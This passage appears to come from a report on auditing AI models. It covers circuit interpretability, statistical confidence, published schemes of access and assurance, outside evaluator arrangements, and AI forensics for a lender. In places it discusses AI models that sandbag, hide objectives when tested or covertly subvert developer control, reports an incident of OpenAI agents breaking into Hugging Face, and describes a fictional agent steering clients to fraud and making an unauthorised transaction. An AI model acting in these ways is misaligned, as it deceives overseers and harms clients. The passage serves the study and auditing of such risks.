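Méloux and colleagues showed in XOR networks that more than one circuit can pass every test. The case study also cites their 2025 paper as evidence of rival circuits in the indirect-object task, but the paper is better evidence about the general problem than about GPT-2.

Circuits that look different may still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines this for subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models, a family of open language models. The model has to choose between "is" and "are" when a nearer noun differs in number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets". The researchers extracted circuits separately from prompts with rarer and more common nouns. In one Pythia model, the circuits averaged 92 connections for the rarest nouns and 109 for the most common. But circuits extracted from one group of nouns worked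 almost as well on the others, with a gap of at most 0.019 accuracy points. Removing a circuit's connections while keeping all the others reduced accuracy to below 1%. These results offer some reassurance to an auditor who wants to know whether a circuit will still matter on new inputs. However, the same discovery procedure produced all of these circuits, so another procedure might still find a competing circuit.

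*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) argues more generally that whether experiments can establish a claim depends on how differently the true mechanism and its closest alternative would behave in the available experiments, where an alternative is any mechanism that would make the claim false. An investigator needs many experiments if the difference is small, and no number will be enough if it is zero.

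Someone who sees only scores cannot distinguish the two lending models whose logs were identical. An auditor who can read the stream after layer 1 needs only one applicant from the district to tell them apart, because the first number will be 4 in the model that penalises the district in layer 1 and 6 in the one that does so only in layer 2. Non-uniqueness is therefore partly a problem of access, and some claims become testable when the auditor can observe or change more of the model. The paper also recommends intervening wherever the relevant units are hidden, and claiming a bound instead of an exact value when a nearby mechanism would make the claim false.

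### Two papers that contradicted each other

Peer review does not always resolve such disagreements. Lan and colleagues open their paper with two peer-reviewed studies that gave different, seemingly credible accounts of one mechanism. Both studied small networks trained on group operations, such as working out the result of two successive reshufflings of five objects. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the networks represent each reshuffling as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the networks instead sort the reshufflings into certain subsets, called cosets, and work with those.

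In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues found that the two earlier explanations were each partly right, and described structure that both had missed. They also tested their own explanation more strictly, by turning it into a mathematical proof of a network's minimum accuracy. For 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. They could not get a meaningful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations.

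A regulator who read only one of the earlier papers would have had a reviewed and plausible but incomplete account. The networks were tiny and the task was purely mathematical, so disagreements about large models may take longer to resolve. But the third study resolved this disagreement by using better tests on the same networks, which supports treating a single mechanistic paper as provisional rather than dismissing the field.

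### Confidence bounds on causal claims

Some of the weaknesses are statistical. Nobody reported a confidence interval for the 87%, so a reader cannot tell whether other sentences could just as easily have given 82% or 92%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a method that supplies such intervals. The investigator specifies which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and a score with a fixed range, such as 1 if the circuit alone picks the same name as the full model and 0 otherwise. The claim is then about the average score over those inputs and interventions, which the investigator can estimate by sampling.

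For n independent samples and a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound known as Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of

average ± √(ln(40) / 2n)

If the average is 0.87, the interval runs from about 0.73 to 1 after 100 samples and from about 0.83 to 0.91 after 1,000. If two methods for finding circuits scored 0.87 and 0.85 on 1,000 samples, the difference could easily be due to chance.

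This formula assumes that the investigator fixed n in advance. An investigator who checks the result after every batch and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often the investigator checks and whenever they stop. The method also lets the investigator concentrate on interventions where they suspect the explanation will fail, then reweight the results so that the average still refers to the stated distribution. In Asiaee's experiments, which included circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, a version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples than the simple bound.

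A certificate of this kind makes the disagreement between 87% and less than 50% explicit, because each figure would have its own interval for its own distribution of interventions. The auditor would still have to argue which distribution is relevant, and a narrow interval would not rule out another circuit that scores as well.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reruns any circuit-finding method on random subsets of the data to guarantee a degree of stability. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud asks researchers to register a prediction before generating the test data, intervene on the model with proper controls, and check the claim on data of a different kind. Tests like these can reveal real differences between circuits. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, circuits built into a model by hand met the formal criteria, while circuits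 discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

### Auditing the research itself

Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of a paper at any time, since much of this knowledge is now in forum threads and private messages. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If an ablation method later proved unreliable, an auditor could find every claim that relied on it.

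Their initial guidelines are simple enough for an auditor to use now:

- Run the method on a random or scrambled model, where it should find nothing.
- Test on randomly chosen data and report the failures.
- Follow a probe with an intervention.
- Repeat patching with several kinds of corrupted prompt.

The platform is still a proposal, and it depends on unpaid work for which researchers currently get little credit. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want the guidelines to develop further before anyone relies on them for certification. Meanwhile, a bank that receives a mechanistic finding about its scoring model can ask the software firm which of these checks it ran, and on which version of the model.

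## Published levels of access and assurance, and what each requires

The software firm can run every check on its scoring model because it holds the model. An outside auditor needs the firm's permission to read or alter activations, and the bank, which sees only the auditor's report, needs a way to tell a thorough audit from a hasty one. Several organisations have published schemes that could help. They grade different things, and none is law, though one supports a law.

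| Scheme | Status | What it grades | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels (January 2026) | Research proposal | How confident an auditor is in conclusions about an AI company | 4 |
| Access Levels (January 2026) | Research proposal | What a developer gives an outside evaluator | 3 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary code under the AI Act | Whether an evaluator's access is "appropriate" | None, but three terms for how advanced a practice is |
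| IEEE 7001 (2021) | Published voluntary standard | How much a system reveals to each group of people | 0 to 5 for each group |
| METR's proposal (October 2026) | Proposal by an evaluator | Nothing; it describes the access an assessment needs | None |
| Anthropic's evaluator tiers (October 2026) | Company policy | Access combined with the right to publish | 3 |

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. An audit at any level covers the company's models and its practices, and higher levels require more time, access and money.

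| Level | Duration | Access to models | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with logits and chains of thought | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, to several systems | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, to all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
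| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data and deployed configurations | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates, and the dates for the two upper levels depend on companies and funders soon starting to invest heavily.

At AAL-1, auditors query several versions of one system, switch its safety filters on and off, run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and interview a few key staff. They can find capabilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not capabilities that need skilled elicitation or anything the company deliberately conceals. The example conclusion for this level is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Accountants use the same negative wording for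 limited assurance.

AAL-2 auditors draw mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read decision records, see parts of the training data and interview staff in several departments. They also use the model's internals to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). These checks can expose careless work, such as reporting only favourable results. For example, the auditors might report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure.

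An AAL-2 audit still relies on the sampled parts being representative and on the company not actively deceiving the auditors. Suppose a company runs 20 variants of its model, one of which has a fault, and the auditors examine 5. They have a 25% chance of examining the faulty one if they pick at random, but the chance may be zero if the company picks. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake portfolio blindness, where auditors find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

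At AAL-3, auditors rely much less on samples. They stay for years, may examine any system or decision, and continuously monitor the company's models and computing use. Their certificates lapse when something important changes, and somebody other than the audited company pays the auditors. They should detect most concealment, including major training runs that the company did not disclose, but a company could still deceive them by compromising the monitoring equipment.

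AAL-4 is meant for readers who expect the company to cheat. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies work in parallel, inspectors arrive unannounced, and engineers take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as checking that the United States and China comply with an agreement on AI safety. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

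Interpretability has a small place on this scale. Auditors at AAL-2 may use internals for one purpose, catching sandbagging and similar behaviour, but "comprehensive interpretability research on models" is listed as a method only at AAL-3. The example conclusion at that level is about computing power, namely that the auditors have seen all major training runs and the company's accounts show no hidden ones above an agreed size. AAL-4 adds no method for studying what a model computes. Its hardware checks can prove which model ran on which chips, but a model with a hidden objective would pass them too. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in current alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3. An auditor could therefore reach the top of the scale, be almost certain that the company has been honest, and still not know whether the model has a hidden objective,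 because the company may not know either.

Ajeya Cotra has a broader doubt about such schemes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she values outside evaluators but thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because the science of how AI might escape human control is young, companies do not make standardised claims that could be cleanly confirmed or refuted, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. The example conclusions partly support her view. Whether the company followed its release procedure and whether it hid a training run are questions with definite answers, and people in other industries already know how to audit them. Nobody has an equally settled way to audit the claim that "the model will not work against its developer". Brundage and colleagues could rightly reply that it is worth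 knowing when a company breaks its own rules, whatever the state of the science, but this supports the lower part of the scale better than the promise of high assurance about the models themselves.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues grade what the evaluator receives, not how confident the evaluator should be afterwards. They consider access to the model, information about it and time separately, then combine them into three Access Levels (ALs). Each level includes everything in the level below.

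| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, earlier versions from training, a version without harmlessness training, raw chains of thought, filters that the evaluator can switch off | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, statements about internal tests, design and performance of the safety filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
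| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Also a description of how the company ran its internal tests, and the settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, logits, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator specifies | Also full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

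Charnock and colleagues expect an evaluator with AL1 to find little more than obvious weaknesses. An evaluator with AL2 can test the safeguards harder, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts leave hidden. AL3 should give the most accurate results, but it also carries the greatest risk to the developer, since an evaluator who can read activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Providing access through an interface or on the developer's premises reduces this risk.

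The three kinds of access are not fully interchangeable. A backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the model, is very hard to find through queries, even for an evaluator who has the whole training set. Better access can save some time, because log-probabilities give more precise results with fewer runs. But an evaluator with only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of documents.

After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the incident at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days at first and six in all. They had so much material to examine that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Their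 access to records was unusually deep, but the shortage of time still lowers the confidence their conclusions deserve.

The names of the levels do not always match their contents. Charnock and colleagues summarise AL1 as "minimal information", but it includes the architecture of the safety filters, which their taxonomy classes as substantial information. AL2 is labelled "substantial information" but adds nothing about the training data. The most important mismatch for claims about internals is that AL2 is described as the grey-box level but does not provide activations, which the taxonomy puts under grey-box access. An evaluator with only AL2 access therefore could not train a linear probe.

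The gap exists because AL2 is based on the access companies had already given. AI companies had given outsiders fine-tuning and log-probabilities at various times, but Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The levels describe what developers have been willing to provide, and nobody chose them based on the evidence a particular claim needs.

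### What the EU Code means by "appropriate"

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing to a legal requirement for outside access. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic (society-wide) risks. Developers can sign the Code to show how they meet these duties, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way.

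Signatories to the Code promise to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code distinguishes three standards of practice that could count as appropriate, but does not list the access each one requires. Charnock and colleagues match the three standards to their own access levels.

| The Code's term | Meaning | Proposed match |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | What model providers accept as the best ways to assess and reduce systemic risk | AL1 |
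| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | AL2 |
| More innovative | More advanced than the state of the art | AL3 |

The third column is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, which neither the Commission nor the Code endorses. They also used the Code's definitions to sort access methods into levels, so the close match between the levels and the Code is not independent evidence that they read the Code correctly. They add that meeting "best practice" or "state of the art" does not guarantee compliance.

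The Code's firmest provisions are more specific than the three terms. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, outside evaluators must get the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures, and those versions' chains of thought. Evaluation teams should receive the model's specification, system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results, as far as these suit the risk and the method. People who test safety measures must also test them under attack. The Code excuses a signatory from using outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if an early search found nobody qualified.

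None of this requires a company to let an outsider read activations. Charnock and colleagues argue that the provisions on eliciting a model's abilities leave room for such access, since activations can reveal sandbagging, but they put it in the "more innovative" class, which is optional for signatories.

What the three terms cover also changes with industry practice. "Best practice" means what providers accept at the time, so if most large developers began to let evaluators train probes, access to activations would move from "more innovative" to "state of the art" and eventually to "best practice" without any change to the Code. The standard could also move the other way, and tying it to what companies accept gives them a collective reason not to be the first to grant more access.

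### IEEE 7001 and the official standards

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers the transparency of autonomous systems, from driverless cars to chatbots and diagnostic software. Its drafters defined transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. The standard has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

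Alan Winfield and other members of the working group described the draft in 2021. For users, the levels were roughly as follows.

| Level | What the system or its maker provides to a user |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual with example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system just did |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what the system would do in a given situation |
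| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user |

A system can reach a high level on this scale with an unfaithful explanation. Telling the refused applicant that they would get the loan with an income of 40,000 resembles level 4, and it is true, but it leaves out the district. The definition requires the information to be honest, but the levels on the user's scale depend on the kind of explanation the system offers, and users cannot compare the explanation with the computation. Under the standard, certifiers and investigators get more technical material, such as design documents and recordings of events. This material helps them reconstruct what a system did, but it is not a mechanistic analysis.

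The best-known official documents on explainability do not grade findings about internals either. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST in 2021, includes a principle called explanation accuracy, which holds that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. This is close to faithfulness, but NIST set no levels for it. The international bodies ISO and IEC have a technical specification on explainability and interpretability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, which helps organisations choose methods but does not rank the evidence those methods produce. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are late with the standards meant to support the AI Act. Mechanistic Validity's five grades therefore have no official counterpart among these documents, and a contract that demands "interpretability evidence to the applicable standard" would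 not specify what level of evidence is required.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a narrower standard that covers access. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristic being tested. This rightly ties access to the claim, but leaves the evaluator and developer to agree on how much is enough.

### METR's proposal and what developers have granted

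METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, published a proposal for assessing AI developers on 14 October 2026. It defines access by comparison with an employee's rather than by a list of technical permissions. Mother Jones quotes its recommendation that independent experimenters should ideally have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions" would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

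A standard that gives evaluators the same access as employees does not go out of date when a new technique appears. Training code is also valuable for checking claims that cannot be settled by examining the finished model, such as which behaviour a company rewarded. However, the standard depends on the company's internal rules. If a firm lets only a few engineers see the model's design, an evaluator with the access of an ordinary safety researcher will not see it.

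The day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems on roughly the same terms as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. A mechanistic claim such as "layer 12 computes the answer" refers to the architecture, so an evaluator who isn't allowed to know it would struggle to test or report the claim. "Employee-level" access therefore covers more documents and conversations than white-box access, but can cover less of the model itself.

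METR is in the top of Anthropic's three tiers. According to Reuters, evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. METR has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic also lists four conditions for an evaluator of frontier models: expertise (including noticing when a model only pretends to be aligned), independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, the last of which its own lowest tier does not meet.

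Four arrangements from 2026 give an idea of how much variety a phrase like "independently assessed" can cover.

| Assessment | What the evaluators could examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought | METR reports that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise |
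| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | The company's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and made no redactions |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Internal systems and staff, but not the architecture | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

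The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four-week pilot resembles AAL-1 in duration, but AAL-1 audits examine a particular system and may not cover models that a company uses only internally. The second row comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state at the start that they worked only from the company's report and that the review was relatively lightweight, and they explain what changes Anthropic could have made to the text. This short statement is more informative than an assurance level would have been, because it shows readers that the review can test the company's reasoning but cannot independently confirm facts about the model.

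The last row comes from an agreement of 16 November between OpenAI and four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI itself says METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and approves the models and documents that Transluce sees.

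Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the most relevant assessor for claims about internals. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse the internals of models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. In January, Charnock and colleagues could find no such pilot on a closed model, so practice has moved towards AL3 within a year. It is unclear how far, because Goodfire describes its access only as "deep", which does not match a level in any of the schemes.

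### One permission under two labels

Two audit reports can use the same label for different permissions. The clearest case is the logits, or raw scores.

Suppose the bank's agent must answer either "approve" or "refuse", and for a certain applicant the logits are 1.1 and 5.0. The probability of approval is

e^1.1 / (e^1.1 + e^5.0) = 1 / (1 + e^3.9) ≈ 2%

if every other word has a negligible score. An auditor who sees the logits gets this figure from one run. An auditor who sees only the answers has to ask repeatedly. After 1,000 runs with 20 approvals, the 95% confidence interval for the probability would still stretch from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Narrowing it to a tenth of a percentage point either way would take around 75,000 runs.

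Brundage and colleagues list logits next to black-box access at AAL-1, but elsewhere in the paper count them among the deeper kinds of access that greater assurance is likely to require. Charnock and colleagues class logits as grey-box access. They provide log-probabilities (logits rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1) at AL2, and the logits themselves only at AL3. The placement of other permissions also varies.

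| What the auditor receives | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | AAL-1, alongside black-box access | Grey-box in the taxonomy, provided at AL3 |
| Activations | Some use of internals from AAL-2, under grey-box access | Grey-box in the taxonomy, provided at AL3 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen data | A form of deeper access, at no stated level | Grey-box, provided at AL2 |

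Casper and colleagues associate fine-tuning with white-box access, so it has carried two colours as well.

Logits can reasonably be treated as either internal information or outputs. Developers have reason to treat them as internal, because researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal details such as the size of a model's layers. For an auditor, they only provide more evidence about outputs. The 2% makes a behavioural claim more precise, but it does not show whether the applicant's district is present in the activations or which layer responds to it. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" based on logits alone therefore has no evidence that could support a claim about the model's internals.

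### Which level each kind of claim needs

None of the schemes matches its levels to kinds of claim, so the matches in the next table are an interpretation, based on what each level permits and what each kind of experiment needs. "Least" means that the claim cannot have direct support with less, not that the artifact proves it.

| Kind of claim | Least artifact | Least access | Nearest AAL | Nearest AL |
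|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: the model refuses 60% of applicants from the district | Test results, with a description of how the testers chose the inputs | Black-box | AAL-1 | AL1 |
| Causal, about an input: the district changes this applicant's score | Paired results that differ only in that input | Black-box | AAL-1 | AL1 |
| Representational: the activations carry the district | A probe tested on new data, with a control on arbitrary labels | Grey-box, with activations | AAL-2 | AL3 |
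| Causal, about a component: layer 1 lowers the score | An ablation or patching result, with the method named and random components as a control | White-box, or an interface that can alter activations | AAL-3 | AL3 |
| Mechanistic: how the layers produce the score | Interventions by several methods that agree, with rival accounts tested | White-box | AAL-3 | AL3 |
| Absence: the model never uses the postcode, or has no hidden objective | None is enough; a bounded search and the training records can support a weaker claim | White-box and outside-the-box | None certifies it | None certifies it |

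The level names in the third row can mislead a buyer. AAL-2 and AL2 are both called "grey-box", but an auditor with AAL-2 may be able to train a probe, while one with exactly AL2 may not. In the fourth and fifth rows, the two scales match on access but differ in everything else. An evaluator with AL3 for five weeks could run a careful patching experiment and produce good evidence about one component, but this would fall far short of AAL-3, which also requires years of monitoring and authority over the whole company. Conversely, an AAL-3 audit that never studied layer 1 would provide no evidence about it.

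The table has no column for IEEE 7001 because its levels depend on who receives the information, and none of its levels for users requires an experiment on internals. METR's proposal is also left out because it doesn't define levels. Employee-like access could cover every row except the last if the employee may read and alter activations.

The table assumes that an outsider is examining a developer's model, and its level columns don't fit the bank well. Brundage and colleagues wrote for a handful of leading AI companies, and an audit costing $300,000 would make no sense for a small lender's scoring model. The two middle columns still apply. To support the claim "layer 1 lowers the score", the bank could ask the software firm for an ablation result on the deployed version, and for an hour in which the bank's own auditor repeats the experiment through an interface.

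Absence claims have pushed at least one assessor towards claims that an audit can reach. Apollo Research's task at OpenAI is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. According to thezvi, it will examine four statements:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
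- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning that led to it would be detectable.

The first claim is about training records and rewards, so testing it requires outside-the-box access. The second is about behaviour. The third is about a finite history, which Apollo can search as thoroughly as the logs allow. An auditor can test the fourth by planting such reasoning and counting how often the monitors catch it. All four claims could be true of a model with a hidden objective, but they make a hidden objective less likely, and each can fail in a way that an auditor would recognise.

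## What can be shown about a model that someone else controls

Most organisations that use an advanced AI model have no agreement that lets them inspect it. They pay to send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The reachable level of a claim is the highest evidence level such an organisation can attain for it with the access it has.

### Finding the reachable level

A party can find this level by listing every test its access permits and asking how strongly the best result of each would support the claim. In symbols,

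R(c, a) = the largest g(t, c) among the tests t that access a permits

where c is the claim and g(t, c) is the evidence level that test t could reach for it. For example, the bank's paired queries to its scoring model reach a high level for the claim "the district lowers this applicant's score", but get it nowhere with "layer 1 applies the penalty".

More access makes more tests possible, so it never lowers the reachable level, though it often leaves it unchanged. For example, activations don't help a bank that already receives a model's scores determine how many applicants the model refuses. A party that lacks the time or skill for the best test will stay below the reachable level. That level can also fall when a developer withdraws a version of its model, because customers can no longer run new tests on that version and have only the evidence they already collected.

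If the developer reports the result of an ablation, the developer may hold strong evidence, but the bank has only the developer's word until somebody checks the experiment. A careful bank therefore records its own findings separately from claims it has taken on trust.

### One incident, three positions

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a method for investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong. Their running example is a fictional financial advice firm that uses another company's model as an agent. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the firm's own store, instructions an attacker hid in the input, a model update, or weak checks on the agent's tools.

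The proposal sorts investigators by access. It uses the familiar names for the access types, but the contents are different.

| Their term | What the investigator holds | Typical holder | Nearest equivalent in the usual terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data, training settings and the pipeline that produced the model | The model's provider | White-box and outside-the-box |
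| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and settings | The firm that deploys the model | Black-box and outside-the-box |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs, timing and the reported version | An outside regulator or response team | Black-box |

"Grey-box" here includes no internals at all, so a reader who sees "grey-box investigation" in an incident report should ask which meaning applies.

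The deployer in the example has the logs, the document store and the records of its own checks. It replays the case and finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the checks ran as configured. This rules out some causes in its own system, but the deployer cannot confirm that the fault lies in the model because it cannot examine the model.

The regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It builds a surrogate model and uses it to show that the harmful behaviour is systematic. But it cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or the inputs, and it learns that the provider has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define access by what an investigator can obtain, not by who the investigator is, so a regulator with a legal right to inspect the model would be in a much better position.

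An incident investigator hired by the firm gets the same access as the firm and has to work quickly. The proposal ranks AI evidence by how fast it disappears, a practice taken from ordinary computer forensics. This is a shortened version of the ranking.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in the processor's memory | Until the next request, or less | The provider, if it set up recording in advance |
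| The full text the model received | Lost after the request unless someone logs it | The deployer, if it kept a log |
| Logs, documents and the agent's memory | As long as the deployer keeps them, though some change over time | The deployer |
| Weights | Stable | The provider |
| Training data and history | Most stable | The provider |

The most durable evidence is often the most useful for finding the cause, but the party that first suffers the harm usually has no access to it. For claims about internals, the first two rows matter most. The activations from the original run are almost always gone, but someone with the same weights and the exact input can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. The deployer's log and the provider's archived weights can therefore together support a finding that neither could support alone. A deployer that fails to log the full input permanently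 loses the ability to have the activations recomputed.

In the example, the provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples, and the final report gives this finding high confidence. It gives the deployer's reconstruction medium confidence and the regulator's observations low confidence. These grades depend on the access behind each finding, not on what the finding claims. The deployer's finding that its checks ran as configured could be the most secure of all, because it is a matter of record. The provider's finding rests on methods for attributing behaviour to training data, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe as often approximate and hard to reproduce. They also note that nobody has yet tried the method on a set of real investigations.

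### A lender's four claims

Suppose the bank now uses a closed language model to summarise loan applications for the employees who decide on them. It reaches the model through an API, an interface for sending requests to software on someone else's computers. The bank writes the instructions, logs every request and answer, and receives a version name with each answer. It wants to make four claims to its customers and supervisors. No published scale covers all four, so the table uses GRADE's terms for the certainty of evidence. The ratings are judgements.

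| Claim | Artifacts available to the bank | Reachable level | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This version of the model wrote this summary | The version name, the bank's logs, regular checks for changes | Low | A signed record from the hardware that ran the model |
| Summaries do not depend on the applicant's name | As many paired requests as the bank wants | High, for the version and names tested | More names, and a new test after every update |
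| The model does not use inferred ethnicity internally | Paired requests, the provider's documents | Very low | An experiment that alters activations |
| The model has no hidden objective | Logs, the system card, outside evaluators' reports | Very low | Access to internals and training records, which would still support only a weaker claim |

The version name is the provider's own statement. It could be mistaken, or the provider might send some requests to a cheaper model under the same name. The bank can check indirectly by sending the same 50 requests every night and comparing the answers with those from the first night. Suppose an unchanged model repeats about 90% of its answers, since it chooses words partly at random, and a different version would repeat only 60%. If the bank raises an alarm when 12 or more answers differ, it will get a false alarm about one night in 300 and miss the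 new version less than 1% of the time. An alarm is good evidence that something changed, but it cannot identify the version. A small update that alters 2% of answers would probably go unnoticed.

Suppose a bank wants to test whether a model's summaries of applications change with the applicant's name. The summaries vary a little even when the bank sends the same application twice, so it cannot claim that they never change with the name. It needs a measurable claim, for example that the name does not affect how often a summary casts doubt on the applicant's income. The bank takes 2,000 real applications and has the model summarise each one twice, once with a name typical of each of two ethnic groups. Employees who cannot see the names mark whether each summary casts doubt on the income. Suppose the two summaries agree on this in 1,900 cases, and in the other 100 only one casts doubt, 50 times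 for each group. The estimated difference is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about one percentage point either way. If the split were 65 to 35, the difference would be 1.5 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 2.5, and the bank would have found an effect.

This is an intervention on the input, so it supports a causal claim without access to the model's internals. But it covers only the names the bank chose and the kind of difference it looked for. The summaries could still vary in tone, or change with a birthplace or the language of a payslip.

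**Inferred ethnicity.** The name test is weak evidence about what happens inside the model. If summaries differ between names, the cause could be something other than ethnicity, such as a name's rarity or the social class it suggests. If they don't differ, the model could still be inferring ethnicity from other details, or using it in two ways that cancel out. The bank can use its queries to bound the size of the effect on summaries, but not to identify which internal quantity produces it.

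A probe would not settle the question either, since it could probably detect ethnicity in the activations of any capable model, whether or not the model uses it. Concept erasure is more useful. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists it among the techniques for outside evaluators. The investigator removes the part of the activations that carries a concept and checks whether the behaviour changes. If the provider erased ethnicity and the 2,000 summaries changed no more than they do between two identical runs, this would be decent evidence that the model does not rely on the erased representation, though it might still use another that the erasure missed.

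A model that hides an objective whenever anyone tests it would leave the same records as a model without one, so the bank's logs can only support a claim such as "we have seen no sign of one in 40,000 summaries". Outside evaluators' reports add some evidence, but the bank has to take their findings on trust. The bank has much better evidence that the model can only return text, which an employee compares with the application before deciding. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish evidence about such safeguards, which limit harm as long as they work, from evidence about the model itself. They regard the two as complementary, and point out that laws often require evidence about the model.

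### Silent version changes

All four ratings apply to one version of the model. Suppose the bank ran its name test in March and the provider changed the model in June without announcing it. The March result is still true of the March model, but for the June model it is only a reason to expect a similar result. The bank may not know that it needs to repeat the test, so if an applicant complains in July about a summary the June model wrote, the bank might respond with evidence about the March model.

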